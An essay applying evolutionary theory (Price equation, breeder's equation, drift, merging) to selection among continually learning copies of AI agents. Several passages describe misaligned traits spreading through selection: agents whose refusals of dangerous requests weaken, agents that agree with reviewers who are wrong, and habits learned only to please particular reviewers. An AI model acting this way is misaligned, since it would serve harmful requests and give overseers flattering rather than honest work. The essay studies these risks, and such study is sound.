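# Selection among diverging AI instances and evolution within a deployment

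## Learning instances, shared checkpoints and the meaning of selection

Selection among AI instances is a change in a population of running copies of one AI model, caused by some copies getting more successors, or more of the work, than others. It can happen only where the copies differ in some lasting way. For most of the history of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants), companies ran identical copies that kept nothing from one task to the next. That is starting to change. Companies now run hundreds or thousands of copies side by side, and researchers are working on models that keep learning while they work. Copies that learn from different work become different, which gives whoever runs them a reason to prefer some over others. Evolutionary biologists have a well-developed theory of what such preferences do to a population, and it is general enough that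 it may cover this case. The populations discussed here have an operator, the company or person who runs the copies and decides which of them to multiply, keep or stop. AI systems that copy themselves outside anyone's control are a separate topic.

### Checkpoints and instances

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. A saved set of weights is a checkpoint. The operator loads the checkpoint and starts one or many running copies. Each running copy, together with whatever it has learned since it started, is an instance. Engineers use the word in much the same way. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 instances of Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, working in parallel on a shared codebase. These instances were agents, which means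 they acted over many steps with tools such as a file editor.

A team of sixteen instances is now small. Each added instance needs more computing power but no further training, so teams can grow quickly. In January 2026, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reported experiments with hundreds of agents on a single software project. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, all running the same model and each confined to its own virtual machine without internet access. Starting from 47 lemmas from an earlier project, the team produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's September announcement of a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According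 to the company, roughly 10,000 concurrent agents reached it in about 88 hours.

These examples establish little beyond scale. Lo and Zhao remark that the OpenAI search resembles evolution because the agents built on promising results, but in their description the agents kept and passed on findings and approaches, and nobody was making more copies of the best agents. In the Anthropic experiment, the only structure the operators imposed was a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers, who shared notes through a common database.

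A more basic reason why large numbers alone do not produce selection is that instances of a frozen model stay alike if they have no lasting memory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes the usual life cycle of a model in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) as four steps (train, freeze, evaluate, deploy), so users receive the same fixed weights that the developer tested. Feedback from users may go into a later version, but that version passes through the same steps, and in the meantime every interaction starts fresh. The instances' answers still vary, because they receive different requests and because language models choose their words partly at random, but these differences end with the conversation. If an operator picked out the ten best instances and copied them, the copies would be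 identical to the original checkpoint.

Continual learning removes this fixed point. The term means learning that takes place during deployment and lasts beyond a single task. The Oxford group illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so that after six months the weights in use are no longer the ones that evaluators tested. The group applies the term only to changes in the weights, not to look-up, as when a chatbot retrieves a user's name from a file. A wider sense that also includes small sets of add-on weights and text files of notes is more useful for studying selection, because an operator can copy a file of lessons as easily as a set of weights. In January 2026 the group judged that continual learning at scale, in the narrower sense, had not yet reached the leading models, and thought it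 fairly distant, but coding agents that keep notes for themselves are already in use.

### A company with 1,000 coding agents

A company might start 1,000 coding agents from one checkpoint and let them learn on the job. The agents are interchangeable at first, but then one works on the payments system, another on the mobile app and a third on clearing old bug reports, and different people correct each one. After a month, the payments agent has learned that its reviewers like small changes with long explanations, while the mobile app agent has learned to skip the explanations. Some agents have picked up habits that make them better at programming in general, and a few have picked up ones that only please a particular reviewer.

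The company also scores each agent, for example by the share of its changes that reviewers accept. It can use these scores in three obvious ways. It can copy the best agents by saving what they have learned and starting new instances from that saved state, perhaps replacing agents that did badly. An agent and all the copies descended from it form a lineage. The company can instead keep the best agents and stop the others, without making copies. Or it can leave all 1,000 running and give the best ones more tasks or more computing power.

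The company can also reset the population by discarding what the agents have learned and restarting them all from a common checkpoint. The agents are then alike, so preferring some over others has no effect until they diverge again. Biologists know a comparable stage, the bottleneck, at which a whole collective starts again from one cell. The effect of a reset depends on which checkpoint the company uses. If it goes back to the original one, the month's learning is lost. If it saves the payments agent's state as the new common checkpoint and starts all 1,000 agents from that, they are equally uniform, but the company has in effect copied one agent 1,000 times and discarded the other 999 lineages.

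### Lewontin's three conditions

Whether any of this amounts to evolution depends on what evolution by natural selection requires. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, traces perhaps the most commonly cited answer to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations (inheritance). In later versions, Lewontin put the third principle in terms of traits, requiring only that offspring resemble their parents more than unrelated individuals. Lewontin argued that a population will evolve as long as all three principles hold.

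Lewontin deliberately left genes out of the list. The population would evolve whether the correlation between parent and offspring came from chromosomes, other material in the cell or culture. Software can easily meet this requirement. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, points out that AI devices could reproduce simply by transferring algorithms from parent to offspring. In the company's case, copying an agent along with its learned weights or notes would produce the correlation.

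The list also doesn't include a struggle for scarce resources. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share grows, although neither deprives the other of anything. Selection among the company's agents likewise doesn't require them to compete actively or be aware of each other.

Selection doesn't have to be blind, although the word "natural" suggests that it does and that a company with a score and a plan is doing something else. Darwin modelled his theory on breeders of dogs, pigeons or cattle, who decide which animals reproduce, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts. Lewontin's second principle doesn't specify why some variants leave more descendants than others, so the reason can be a drought or a manager's decision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), distinguish "breeder"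 scenarios, in which people set the criterion and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which no one does, and they count both as evolution. The 1,000-agent company looks like a breeder, but it is less clear how one would establish this for a real deployment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction will be hard to use in regulation until someone ties it to measurable thresholds.

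Selection can also act on agents that learn from corrections, even though their changes are directed, usually toward better work, while new variants in biology arise without regard to what would be useful. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of Godfrey-Smith's *Philosophy of Biology*, notes that neither Darwin's summary nor Lewontin's requires variation to be random, and that selection can operate where new variants already tend toward useful traits.

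Lewontin also describes an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues that shows how little selection requires. The experimenters put a copying enzyme and the chemical building blocks of RNA in a test tube and added RNA as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and those that replicated faster took over the mixture. When the experimenters added a substance that slows replication, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance, both doubled in 1.0 minute. The experimenters chose the conditions, including the inhibitor, but did not design the mutant that did best under them.

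Copying fits Lewontin's scheme well. Retaining some agents and stopping the rest fits less well, since nothing reproduces, but philosophers have loosened the scheme in ways that would include it. *Natural Selection* reports a reformulation by Papale that drops reproduction, and *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) recovers Lewontin's conditions from more general ones in which differential persistence replaces differential fitness. On either view, a population from which the operator removes the low scorers is undergoing selection, although it will run out of variety and members unless learning or copying supplies more. Favouring the best agents with extra work fits least well of the three, because it changes who does the work but not which agents exist. Still, if 50 favoured agents handle half of the company's tasks, then half of its code reflects their habits, much as it would if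 they had many more copies. It therefore makes sense to define an instance's fitness broadly, as the number of copies, or the amount of future work, that its lineage obtains relative to others.

Lewontin's conditions make evolution likely but don't guarantee it, because imperfect inheritance can offset differences in reproduction. Godfrey-Smith's chapter describes a hypothetical population in which tall individuals have slightly more offspring, but those offspring are slightly shorter than their parents, so the average height stays the same. Something similar could happen in the company if copies of its best agents lost their advantage as soon as they moved to unfamiliar projects. The Price equation handles such cases by separating the effect of reproduction from the effect of imperfect inheritance.

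### Selection among instances and learning within one

Agents that learn will change whether or not anyone selects among them, so learning needs to be distinguished from selection. *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983) distinguishes transformational from variational processes. In a transformational process, the whole changes because each member changes. For example, the population of stars evolves because every star passes through the same life history, from birth to red giant to white dwarf. In a variational process, the whole changes because some types become more common and others disappear, even if individual members do not change. Levins and Lewontin knew of no variational process other than the evolution of living things.

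The company's agents could change in either way. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 have the habit of running every test before they submit a change, and that no agent ever acquires or loses the habit. Each week the company copies and stops agents according to their scores, and an agent with the habit leaves on average one and a half times as many successors as an agent without it (counting an agent that simply carries on as its own successor). The simplest model of selection, the replicator dynamics, gives the share of agents with the habit after each round as

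p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B),

where p is the share before the round and W_A and W_B are the average numbers of successors of agents with and without the habit. With these numbers 143 agents have the habit after one round, 200 after two and about 865 after ten. No individual agent has learned anything.

Now suppose that the company does not copy or stop any agents, but reviewers keep rejecting untested changes and the agents learn from this. After ten weeks, 865 of them might again run every test. The company's totals would be the same in both histories, and only following individual agents would reveal which one had occurred. The resulting populations would still differ, because copying whole agents also spreads everything else the successful ones had learned, while learning from the reviewers adds one habit to whatever each agent already knew.

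A company that copies its best learning agents would combine learning with selection. Lo and Zhao model this combination and call it Lamarckian, because individuals improve during their lives and pass the improvements on. In their Darwinian case, each individual's inherited behaviour stays fixed and all change comes from selection.

For any operator in the company's position, the first question is whether favouring the best instances creates selection. It may not, if high scores mostly reflect easy assignments, or if the copies do not carry over what made the originals good. If it does, the second question is which traits it would produce that no one chose. The Oxford group describes how CodeBot, learning from user satisfaction, might gradually refuse fewer dangerous requests, because users who push back against a refusal usually turn out to have legitimate reasons. In that example, a single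 model changes through learning. Among 1,000 agents, the one whose refusals had weakened most might also have the happiest users, and the company, looking only at its scores, would pick it to copy.

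## How copies of one model come to differ and what they pass on

When a company copies the agent with the happiest users, the copies will please people in the same way only if they receive what that agent learned. An agent can store what it learns in the current conversation, in files of notes, in the prompts and code around the model, in a small set of add-on weights, or in the main weights. Where the learning is stored affects how instances grow apart, how much of the difference reaches a copy, and whether people can read or undo that difference.

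*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn on the job, distinguishes updates in three ways, all of them matters of degree. Updates are unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that the developer evaluated before release. They are legible if people can read what has changed, as in a text file, and inscrutable if they can't, as is usual with weights. Many instances may share an update, or only one may have it. The essay describes unbounded, inscrutable updates as the most dangerous because developers cannot easily spot a change of goals or remove the memories behind it. For selection, sharing matters most, since a population whose members share every update stays uniform.

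### Where an instance keeps what it has learned

Differences that come only from an instance's context (the text it is working from) normally end with the session, but an operator can pass them on before then by copying the conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a helper agent usually starts without the main agent's notes. Anthropic's documentation describes one exception, a fork, which inherits the main agent's whole conversation and standing instructions. People can read everything a fork inherits, and closing the session undoes the inheritance.

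Claude Code also keeps notes between sessions. Its "auto memory", on by default in local sessions, records users' preferences and corrections, facts about ongoing projects, and pointers to outside information. The notes are plain text files, with a separate set for each code repository on each machine. Claude Code does not share them across machines, so two developers who correct Claude differently end up with different agents. Copying the files gives a new instance the same notes, and anyone can open them and delete a line. The new instance may not act on the notes, however, because Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file at the start of a conversation, and Claude must choose to open the rest.

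A copy can also inherit mistakes. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of online notes, summarises an experiment with the video game Pokémon Red from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). Claude had recorded a building as being on the wrong side of a mountain and kept falling off the same ledge. Neither a run with the wrong note nor a run without memory got past the mountain, but a run with the corrected note reached the next city at action 1,935. Old notes can also be worse than none. Bronsdon's *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (2026) cites a test in which the facts changed and an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, against 0.31 for an agent with no memory. Inherited notes meet Lewontin's third condition because they make copies resemble the original, whether or not they help the copies do well.

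Some agents can rewrite their harness, which is the set of instructions, tools and checklists around the model. A copy inherits these edits as ordinary text and code, which engineers can inspect and reverse. *Disentangling Agent Self-Evolution*, a summary of a May 2026 paper by Minhua Lin and colleagues, separates the ability to write such edits from the ability to benefit from them. Weak models write edits about as useful as those of strong models. *The agent that updates the harness is not the bottleneck*, a commentary on the same paper, points out that the agent doing the task must be capable enough to load and follow the edits. A copy that runs on a smaller model could therefore inherit the whole harness but benefit little from it.

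Add-on weights store learning in the model itself. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, freezes the main weights and trains a small extra set, the adapter. Instances diverge when their adapters train on different work. A copy of the adapter on the same base model carries over everything the original learned in this way, and removing it restores the base model. People cannot read an adapter as they read a note, though, or delete a single lesson from it. The biologist Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, draws the same comparison with Lamarck as Lo and Zhao, and remarks that a weight file makes trivial a kind of inheritance that biology rejected. (A later section takes up how much this speeds up evolution.)

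Training can also change the main weights. Copies are again exact, but people can't interpret the updates, and over many rounds the updates can take the model as far from its first checkpoint as the operator allows. The operator can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but the model then loses everything it has learned since.

### What deployed products do in late 2026

Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, is the clearest case of a product whose main weights change through live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. If the new checkpoint passes tests for regressions, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison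 on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer learns continually, but as a single shared line. Everyone's feedback goes into one model and each checkpoint replaces the last, though two versions may be in use during a comparison. In Levins and Lewontin's terms, the change is transformational. The training method favours this arrangement. Cursor explained this in connection with Tab, an earlier model that suggests code as people type. The calculation only works with data from the version in training, so the company has to release each new version to get fresh data. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is noisy and needs large batches. A thousand separately trained Composers would each have about a thousandth of the feedback to learn from. However, Cursor is exploring versions for particular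 organisations or types of work, which would split the line into several.

Dotson (2026) reports in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* that customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform can use reinforcement learning to train supported models on their own organisation's data, and that each improvement becomes the next baseline. This gives each customer its own line of models. Selection among these lines would require someone to compare them and copy the better ones from one customer to another.

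Products that store learning as text can produce many lineages or one, depending on how developers set them up. Claude Code's notes diverge by machine and repository. In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for companies that run agents, several agents can share a memory store, or each user can have a separate one. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session each memory came from and a way to restore earlier versions, so these updates are about as easy to read and reverse as any. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns that no single agent could see, and pools what the agents have learned. According to Anthropic's documentation, a dream leaves the old store intact and writes a new one, merging duplicates and replacing contradicted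 entries with the latest value.

In December 2026 the software company Salesforce announced a similar product, Agent Memory. Dotson (2026), in *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, gives the example of a customer who tells a sales agent about plans to expand into Europe. A marketing agent could then use that information. Sharing memory this way makes agents more alike, but other companies are moving towards more individual models. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, describes First Person Labs, a young company that wants to personalise AI more than the memories of ChatGPT and Claude Code do.

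The most divergent populations of instances may not appear in public products. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that AI companies might keep agents with unbounded updates mostly internal and release snapshots of them after evaluation. Customers would then see a series of fixed checkpoints, and any selection among long-diverged instances would happen inside the company.

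### Training a new model on an old one's output

An operator can pass on a model's learning by copying a file, training a new model on the old one's outputs, or merging several models into one. Gilestro treats the last two as forms of inheritance and tests them in simulations, small trained networks and language models.

The simulation represents a model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts or skills, each with a probability of appearing in the model's output. To produce a child, it draws n samples from the parent and sets the child's probabilities to the frequencies in the sample. An item with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will often be missing from 200 samples, in which case its probability in the child is zero and the child cannot pass it on.

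This procedure is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model in population genetics of change without selection. Each generation replaces the whole population with a random sample of the previous one, drawn with replacement. Variants become more or less common by luck, which is chance drift. As *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) explains, in a finite population one variant eventually takes over and the others disappear. Gilestro measures diversity by H, the probability that two items drawn at random from the model's knowledge differ. On average it shrinks as

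H_t = H_0(1 − 1/n)^t,

where t is the number of generations. With 200 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 138 generations. The "population" in this calculation is the set of samples from which one child learns, so the formula describes losses along a single line of models.

Trained networks don't follow the formula exactly. Some spread probability onto items they have never seen and lose diversity more slowly, while an image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. The generator started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit and was down to one after fifteen generations of training on its own output. When Gilestro made 10% of each generation's data real digits, all thirty kinds survived. In the simulation, the protection depends on the number of real examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. One real example per generation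 preserves two thirds of the original diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the training set is.

These losses occur when an operator trains a successor on the best agent's transcripts, but not when the operator copies weights or notes. The rare skills that made this agent better than the others may be lost first.

### What merging does to variation

Gilestro shows that having several parents does not make a child less likely to lose a rare skill if the parents' outputs are averaged. With more parents, it is more likely that at least one has the skill, but averaging dilutes it in the same proportion.

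For example, suppose that one of four parents has a skill that appears in 1 of every 1,000 of its outputs, and that the child learns from 100 samples. If the child learns from one parent chosen at random, it has a 25% chance of getting the parent with the skill and then a 9.5% chance of seeing the skill, or 2.4% overall. If it learns from the average of all four, the skill appears in 1 of every 4,000 outputs, and the chance of seeing it is 2.5%. The two chances converge as the skill gets rarer, but for common skills, the child is more likely to see the skill if it learns from the average.

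Fleeming Jenkin raised this problem against Darwin's theory in 1867. He argued that if offspring were a blend of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage and selection could never establish it. In Mendel's account, traits pass on whole or not at all. The equivalent for models is to give the child each skill at the strength it has in the parent where it is strongest. If the four parents in the example agree on nearly everything else, the chance of seeing the skill in the child returns to about 9.5%. The operator then needs a reliable test of which parent is best at each skill.

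In practice, engineers usually average the parents' weights, which is not quite the same as averaging their outputs, or keep the specialists separate and route each question to the right one. Gilestro compared the two methods using LoRA specialists on deliberately hard tasks. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average scored 0.41, no better than the best single specialist, while routing scored 0.50 and was ahead in all three repeats. But on easier tasks with the same model, merges of three specialists beat every parent, by 0.87 to 0.81, because only the merged models were competent at everything. Biologists call this benefit of recombination the Fisher–Muller effect, in which useful variants that arose in different individuals come together in one descendant.

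Repeated merging was much riskier. In the experiment closest to the company's situation, Gilestro started three lineages from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each of six generations, every lineage inherited its parent's adapter and learned one new skill from 300 new examples, plus 150 old ones to reduce forgetting. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders. Those that never merged ended with an average accuracy of 0.80. Those that merged with another lineage every generation did about as well for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. When merges could be rejected for not improving on the unchanged parent, the lineages ended at 0.79, and by the last generation every merge was rejected.

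Gilestro also added selection by replacing the lowest-scoring lineage after each generation with a copy of the highest-scoring one. This raised the average early on but hardly changed the final result (0.804 against 0.796 without merging). It is a weak test of selection because there were only three lineages, and all of them would learn all six skills anyway.

### When lineages can no longer merge

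Gilestro found that merging failed when two models had learned conflicting conventions, meaning different ways to answer the same kind of question, rather than when they had spent longer learning apart. When two small image classifiers learned the same task from different random starts, their average performed poorly only because equivalent parts sat in different places, and aligning those parts removed almost all of the extra error. When the classifiers had learned contradictory labels for the same images, aligning them did not help. As the share of contradictory labels increased, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

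Divergence did no harm when the copies' training did not conflict. Gilestro trained pairs of classifiers on different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each scored about 0.50 alone because it had forgotten the other's classes, but averaging the two produced a model that scored 0.955. Language models that trained for longer on unrelated skills also merged better. Across 39 pairs of language-model specialists, the best predictor of damage from merging was how often the two models disagreed on the same questions (rank correlation 0.45). The distance between their weight changes did not predict this damage.

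Conflict between skills explains the failures between pairs well, but the six-generation experiment shows that it cannot be the only reason repeated merging fails. Two of the skills in that experiment had conflicting answer formats, "yes/no" and "1/2", and Gilestro reran it with these skills either at the start or at the end. When they were placed at the end, the lineages began to collapse in the fourth generation, before they reached the conflict. Gilestro concludes that conflicts determine how much damage each merge does, while the timing of the collapse depends on something that grows with the generations, either the adapter's age or the number of skills in it.

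The company's payments and mobile app agents already have such a conflict, because their habits about explanations are opposite. If both habits are in the weights and nothing in a request shows which team it comes from, a merged agent can't satisfy both teams' reviewers. It may be able to keep both habits if each request names the team, since it can then learn to apply each habit only to that team's requests.

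### Which arrangements leave selection something to act on

The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Lasting differences between instances | What the operator can select |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model without lasting memory | None | Nothing |
| One model that learns from everyone's use | None, except while two versions are on trial | At most, one version over another |
| One memory store for all agents | Few | Individual notes, but hardly any agents |
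| Separate notes or harnesses on a frozen model | Many, mostly legible | Agents together with their notes |
| Separate adapters or main weights | Many, mostly inscrutable | Whole lineages |
| Separate learning with regular averaging into one model | Only those that arise between merges | Instances, until the next merge |
| Separate specialists with routing | Many | Which specialists get more work |

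A shared store removes most of the differences between agents, but selection is still possible because some notes may spread more widely or last longer than others (a later section discusses how values might spread this way).

When agents store what they learn as text, operators can also copy a single lesson instead of a whole agent. If the payments agent discovers a useful trick, the company can add one line to every agent's notes without spreading the payments agent's other habits. This is much harder when the trick is stored in weights, because the company has to copy the whole adapter, merge it and risk diluting the trick, or train the other agents on examples. Selection on whole lineages is therefore most likely where agents store what they learn in separate weights, which is also where people can read the least of what they are copying.

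## When copying the best instances counts as Darwinian selection

Copying the best of the company's 1,000 coding agents satisfies Lewontin's conditions if the copies inherit the habits that earned the high scores. Those habits can then spread even if their advantage doesn't last. Godfrey-Smith points out that if tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, average height rises even when tall and short individuals do equally well in the next generation. Similarly, if in March the company copies agents that write long explanations, the April agents will write longer explanations than the March agents did, even if reviewers stop caring about explanations in April.

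Keeping the best agents and stopping the others is what Godfrey-Smith calls culling. He considers it a part of natural selection that isn't sufficient alone, and sees little point in asking how small a part still counts as natural selection. For the company, how it replaces the stopped agents matters more. If it uses copies of the survivors, their habits spread, but if it uses fresh instances of the original checkpoint, the high scorers stay and no new agents inherit their habits.

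Selection also depends on how quickly individuals reproduce. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that each split into two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but the faster type doubles daily while the slower one grows by a factor of 1.41 a day. An operator who wants to know which lineages are growing fastest therefore has to count copies per week as well as copies per agent.

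*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models something close to favouring. In this simulation, each user has a language model and an attitude with which to prompt it. A user compares rewards with a randomly chosen peer and adopts the peer's choices with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_peer − π_own))),

where π is a user's total reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and β sets the strength of selection. At β = 0 users switch half the time whatever the rewards, and at high β they switch almost only to peers who did better. With moderate β and occasional random changes, the population never settles on one type. Nothing in this process copies a model, but the more successful models get more of the work. Real favouring would have a further effect, because agents that learn on the job learn more when they do more jobs.

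### Separating selection from learning

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, divides any change in a population's average into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is an agent's value of some trait before the round, z̄ is the average of z over all agents, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. Each agent has w successors, including itself if it carries on, and w̄ is the average of w. Δz is the average trait value of an agent's successors minus the agent's own earlier value. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to have more successors. E means the average over all agents before the round.

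Suppose a company has four agents, and the trait is the share of changes that an agent tests before submitting them. The agents start at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, an average of 50%. The company stops the first agent, keeps the other three, and makes one copy of the fourth. With no learning, the new average would be 65%, so the first term, selection among instances, is 15 percentage points. If each of the four resulting agents also learns to test 10 points more, the second term, change within lineages, is 10 points and the average ends at 75%.

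The second term covers losses as well as learning, for example when a copy starts without some of its original's notes. Frank (2011) explains in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that this term also weights each agent by its number of successors. Anything the first of the four agents might have learned therefore does not count. Frank adds that selection often improves a trait while imperfect transmission erodes it.

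*Beneath the Surface* (2026) illustrates how much the second term can vary for AI agents. It followed 16 parent agents, in four groups of four, and measured how their modified offspring performed. In one group, the best parent's offspring scored an average of 2.0 points lower than the parent, while in another the best parent's offspring gained 19.6 points. The highest-scoring parent's offspring will not necessarily improve the most.

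Learning and selection are harder to separate if the agents that get copied are also the fastest learners. Suppose that only the fourth agent learns, and that it and its copy both move from 80% to 100%. The second term is again 10 points, but learning improved the agents present before the round by an average of only 5 points. The other 5 points arise because the company copied the one agent that learned. Godfrey-Smith shows that this overlap can be included in either term. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers to count it as selection, but Godfrey-Smith finds neither choice better in principle.

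The Price equation also doesn't identify causes. If the agents with the most copies happen to use tabs instead of spaces, the covariance is positive whether or not tabs helped them. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait are part of the reason for the differences in reproduction. A trait can also spread by accident or because it accompanies another trait that helps.

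### How much one round of copying achieves

Animal breeders use a simpler formula to predict the result of choosing parents:

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the average score of the selected agents minus the average score of all agents. The response, R, is the change in the average score in the next round. Heritability, h², is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the copies' scores from their originals' scores. Copies keep all of their originals' advantage when the slope is 1 and none of it when the slope is 0.

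The breeder's equation is a special case of the Price equation. Okasha's version of the latter, which Godfrey-Smith reproduces, can be written as

Δz̄ = h²S + Cov(w, e)/w̄ + (a + h²z̄ − z̄),

where a is the intercept of the prediction line and e is the amount by which an agent's copies lie above or below it. The last bracket is the change that would occur if every agent had equally many copies. The middle term is nonzero if the agents with the most copies pass on their scores unusually well or badly. When both are zero, only h²S remains.

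Suppose the company's 1,000 agents score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the company replaces them all with ten copies of each of the top 100. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top 10% average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, a number breeders call the selection intensity. S is therefore 17.55 points, and the selected agents average 87.55.

If a fifth of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences in skill and the rest from luck, such as easy tasks or a generous reviewer, heritability is 0.2. The next round's average then rises by 0.2 × 17.55, or about 3.5 points, to 73.5. If scores differ only by luck, heritability is zero and the average stays at 70, even though the company chose the same number of agents by the same rule.

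In both cases, the first term of the Price equation for the score is 17.55. The second term is −14.04 if heritability is 0.2 and −17.55 if it is zero. The selected agents averaged 87.55 and their copies average 73.5, mostly because the originals had good luck that the copies did not inherit, but a manager might think that copying damages agents. The company could check whether it does by copying some agents chosen at random, assigning the copies new tasks at random, and comparing their scores with the originals' scores.

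Better measurement makes selection stronger. If the company averages each agent's score over five rounds with independent luck before choosing, the share of the variance due to lasting differences rises from 0.2 to 0.56. The gain from copying the top 10% is then about 5.9 points instead of 3.5. This takes five times as long unless the company can run the tests in parallel.

The calculation assumes that scores are roughly bell-shaped, that copies face the same kind of work as their originals, and that nothing else changes the average. Learning that raises every agent's score equally would add to the result. It is a more serious problem if the best agents differ from the others in how well they pass on their advantage. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, three of six individuals have height 1 and three have height 2. Five of them each leave one offspring of their own height. The sixth, which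 is tall, leaves four tall offspring and three short ones. Height is heritable and taller individuals have more offspring, but the average height remains 1.5.

### Traits that the company does not score

Consider a trait that nobody measures, such as readiness to agree with a reviewer who is wrong, and suppose that its inherited part has a correlation of 0.3 with the inherited part of the score. One round of selection then shifts it by

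1.755 × √0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24

standard deviations of its inherited part. The shift is modest, but if the variation and the correlation persisted, it would exceed one standard deviation after five rounds. The company's better measurement, which raised heritability to 0.56, would speed up this side effect too, to about 0.39 per round. A more accurate score helps only with what it measures.

Unmeasured traits also shift by chance, because the selected agents are a small sample. This shift is typically about the trait's standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of agents kept. The comparison below uses the same population and a heritability of 0.2.

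| Agents kept out of 1,000 | Expected gain in score | Expected shift in the unmeasured trait (standard deviations) | Typical random shift in the same trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 points | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5.3 points | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 6.5 points | 0.43 | 0.99 |

Keeping fewer agents raises the score faster but makes the agents' other traits less predictable. If the company copies only its best agent, chance has more influence than selection on whether the new population agrees too readily, and all 1,000 agents will be alike in this respect. Even without selection, chance removes half of the inherited variety in about seven rounds if the company keeps ten agents each round, and in about 69 rounds if it keeps 100.

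In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection against a control group. Each run had 20 agents based on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts (their standing instructions). For 25 rounds, the agents multiplied and subtracted five-digit numbers. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. One market fined agents for wrong answers. Another ignored mistakes but charged agents for every token they wrote. In the control condition, the researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with offspring of randomly chosen parents.

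| Condition (ten runs each) | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and make fewer mistakes (the correlation across all 1,751 agents was 0.82), so selection for short answers also removed the working. The agents couldn't have planned this, because they had no memory and never learned the payment rules or their results.

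Accuracy also seemed to rise in the control condition, so without the control one might have credited selection with the whole rise from 37% to 94%. The change in the control was not statistically significant over ten runs, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, a tendency that belongs to the second term of the Price equation. The comparison with the control shows that selection accounts for three of the four changes in the two markets, but not clearly for the rise in token use in the market where mistakes were costly.

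### Systems that copy the best variants

Engineers copied successful learners long before anyone ran teams of language-model agents. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Max Jaderberg and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained many networks in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the speed of learning. The method periodically compared the networks' performance. In one version, it replaced the weights and settings of each network in the bottom 20% with those of a randomly chosen network from the top 20%. It then changed the copied settings slightly, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continued.

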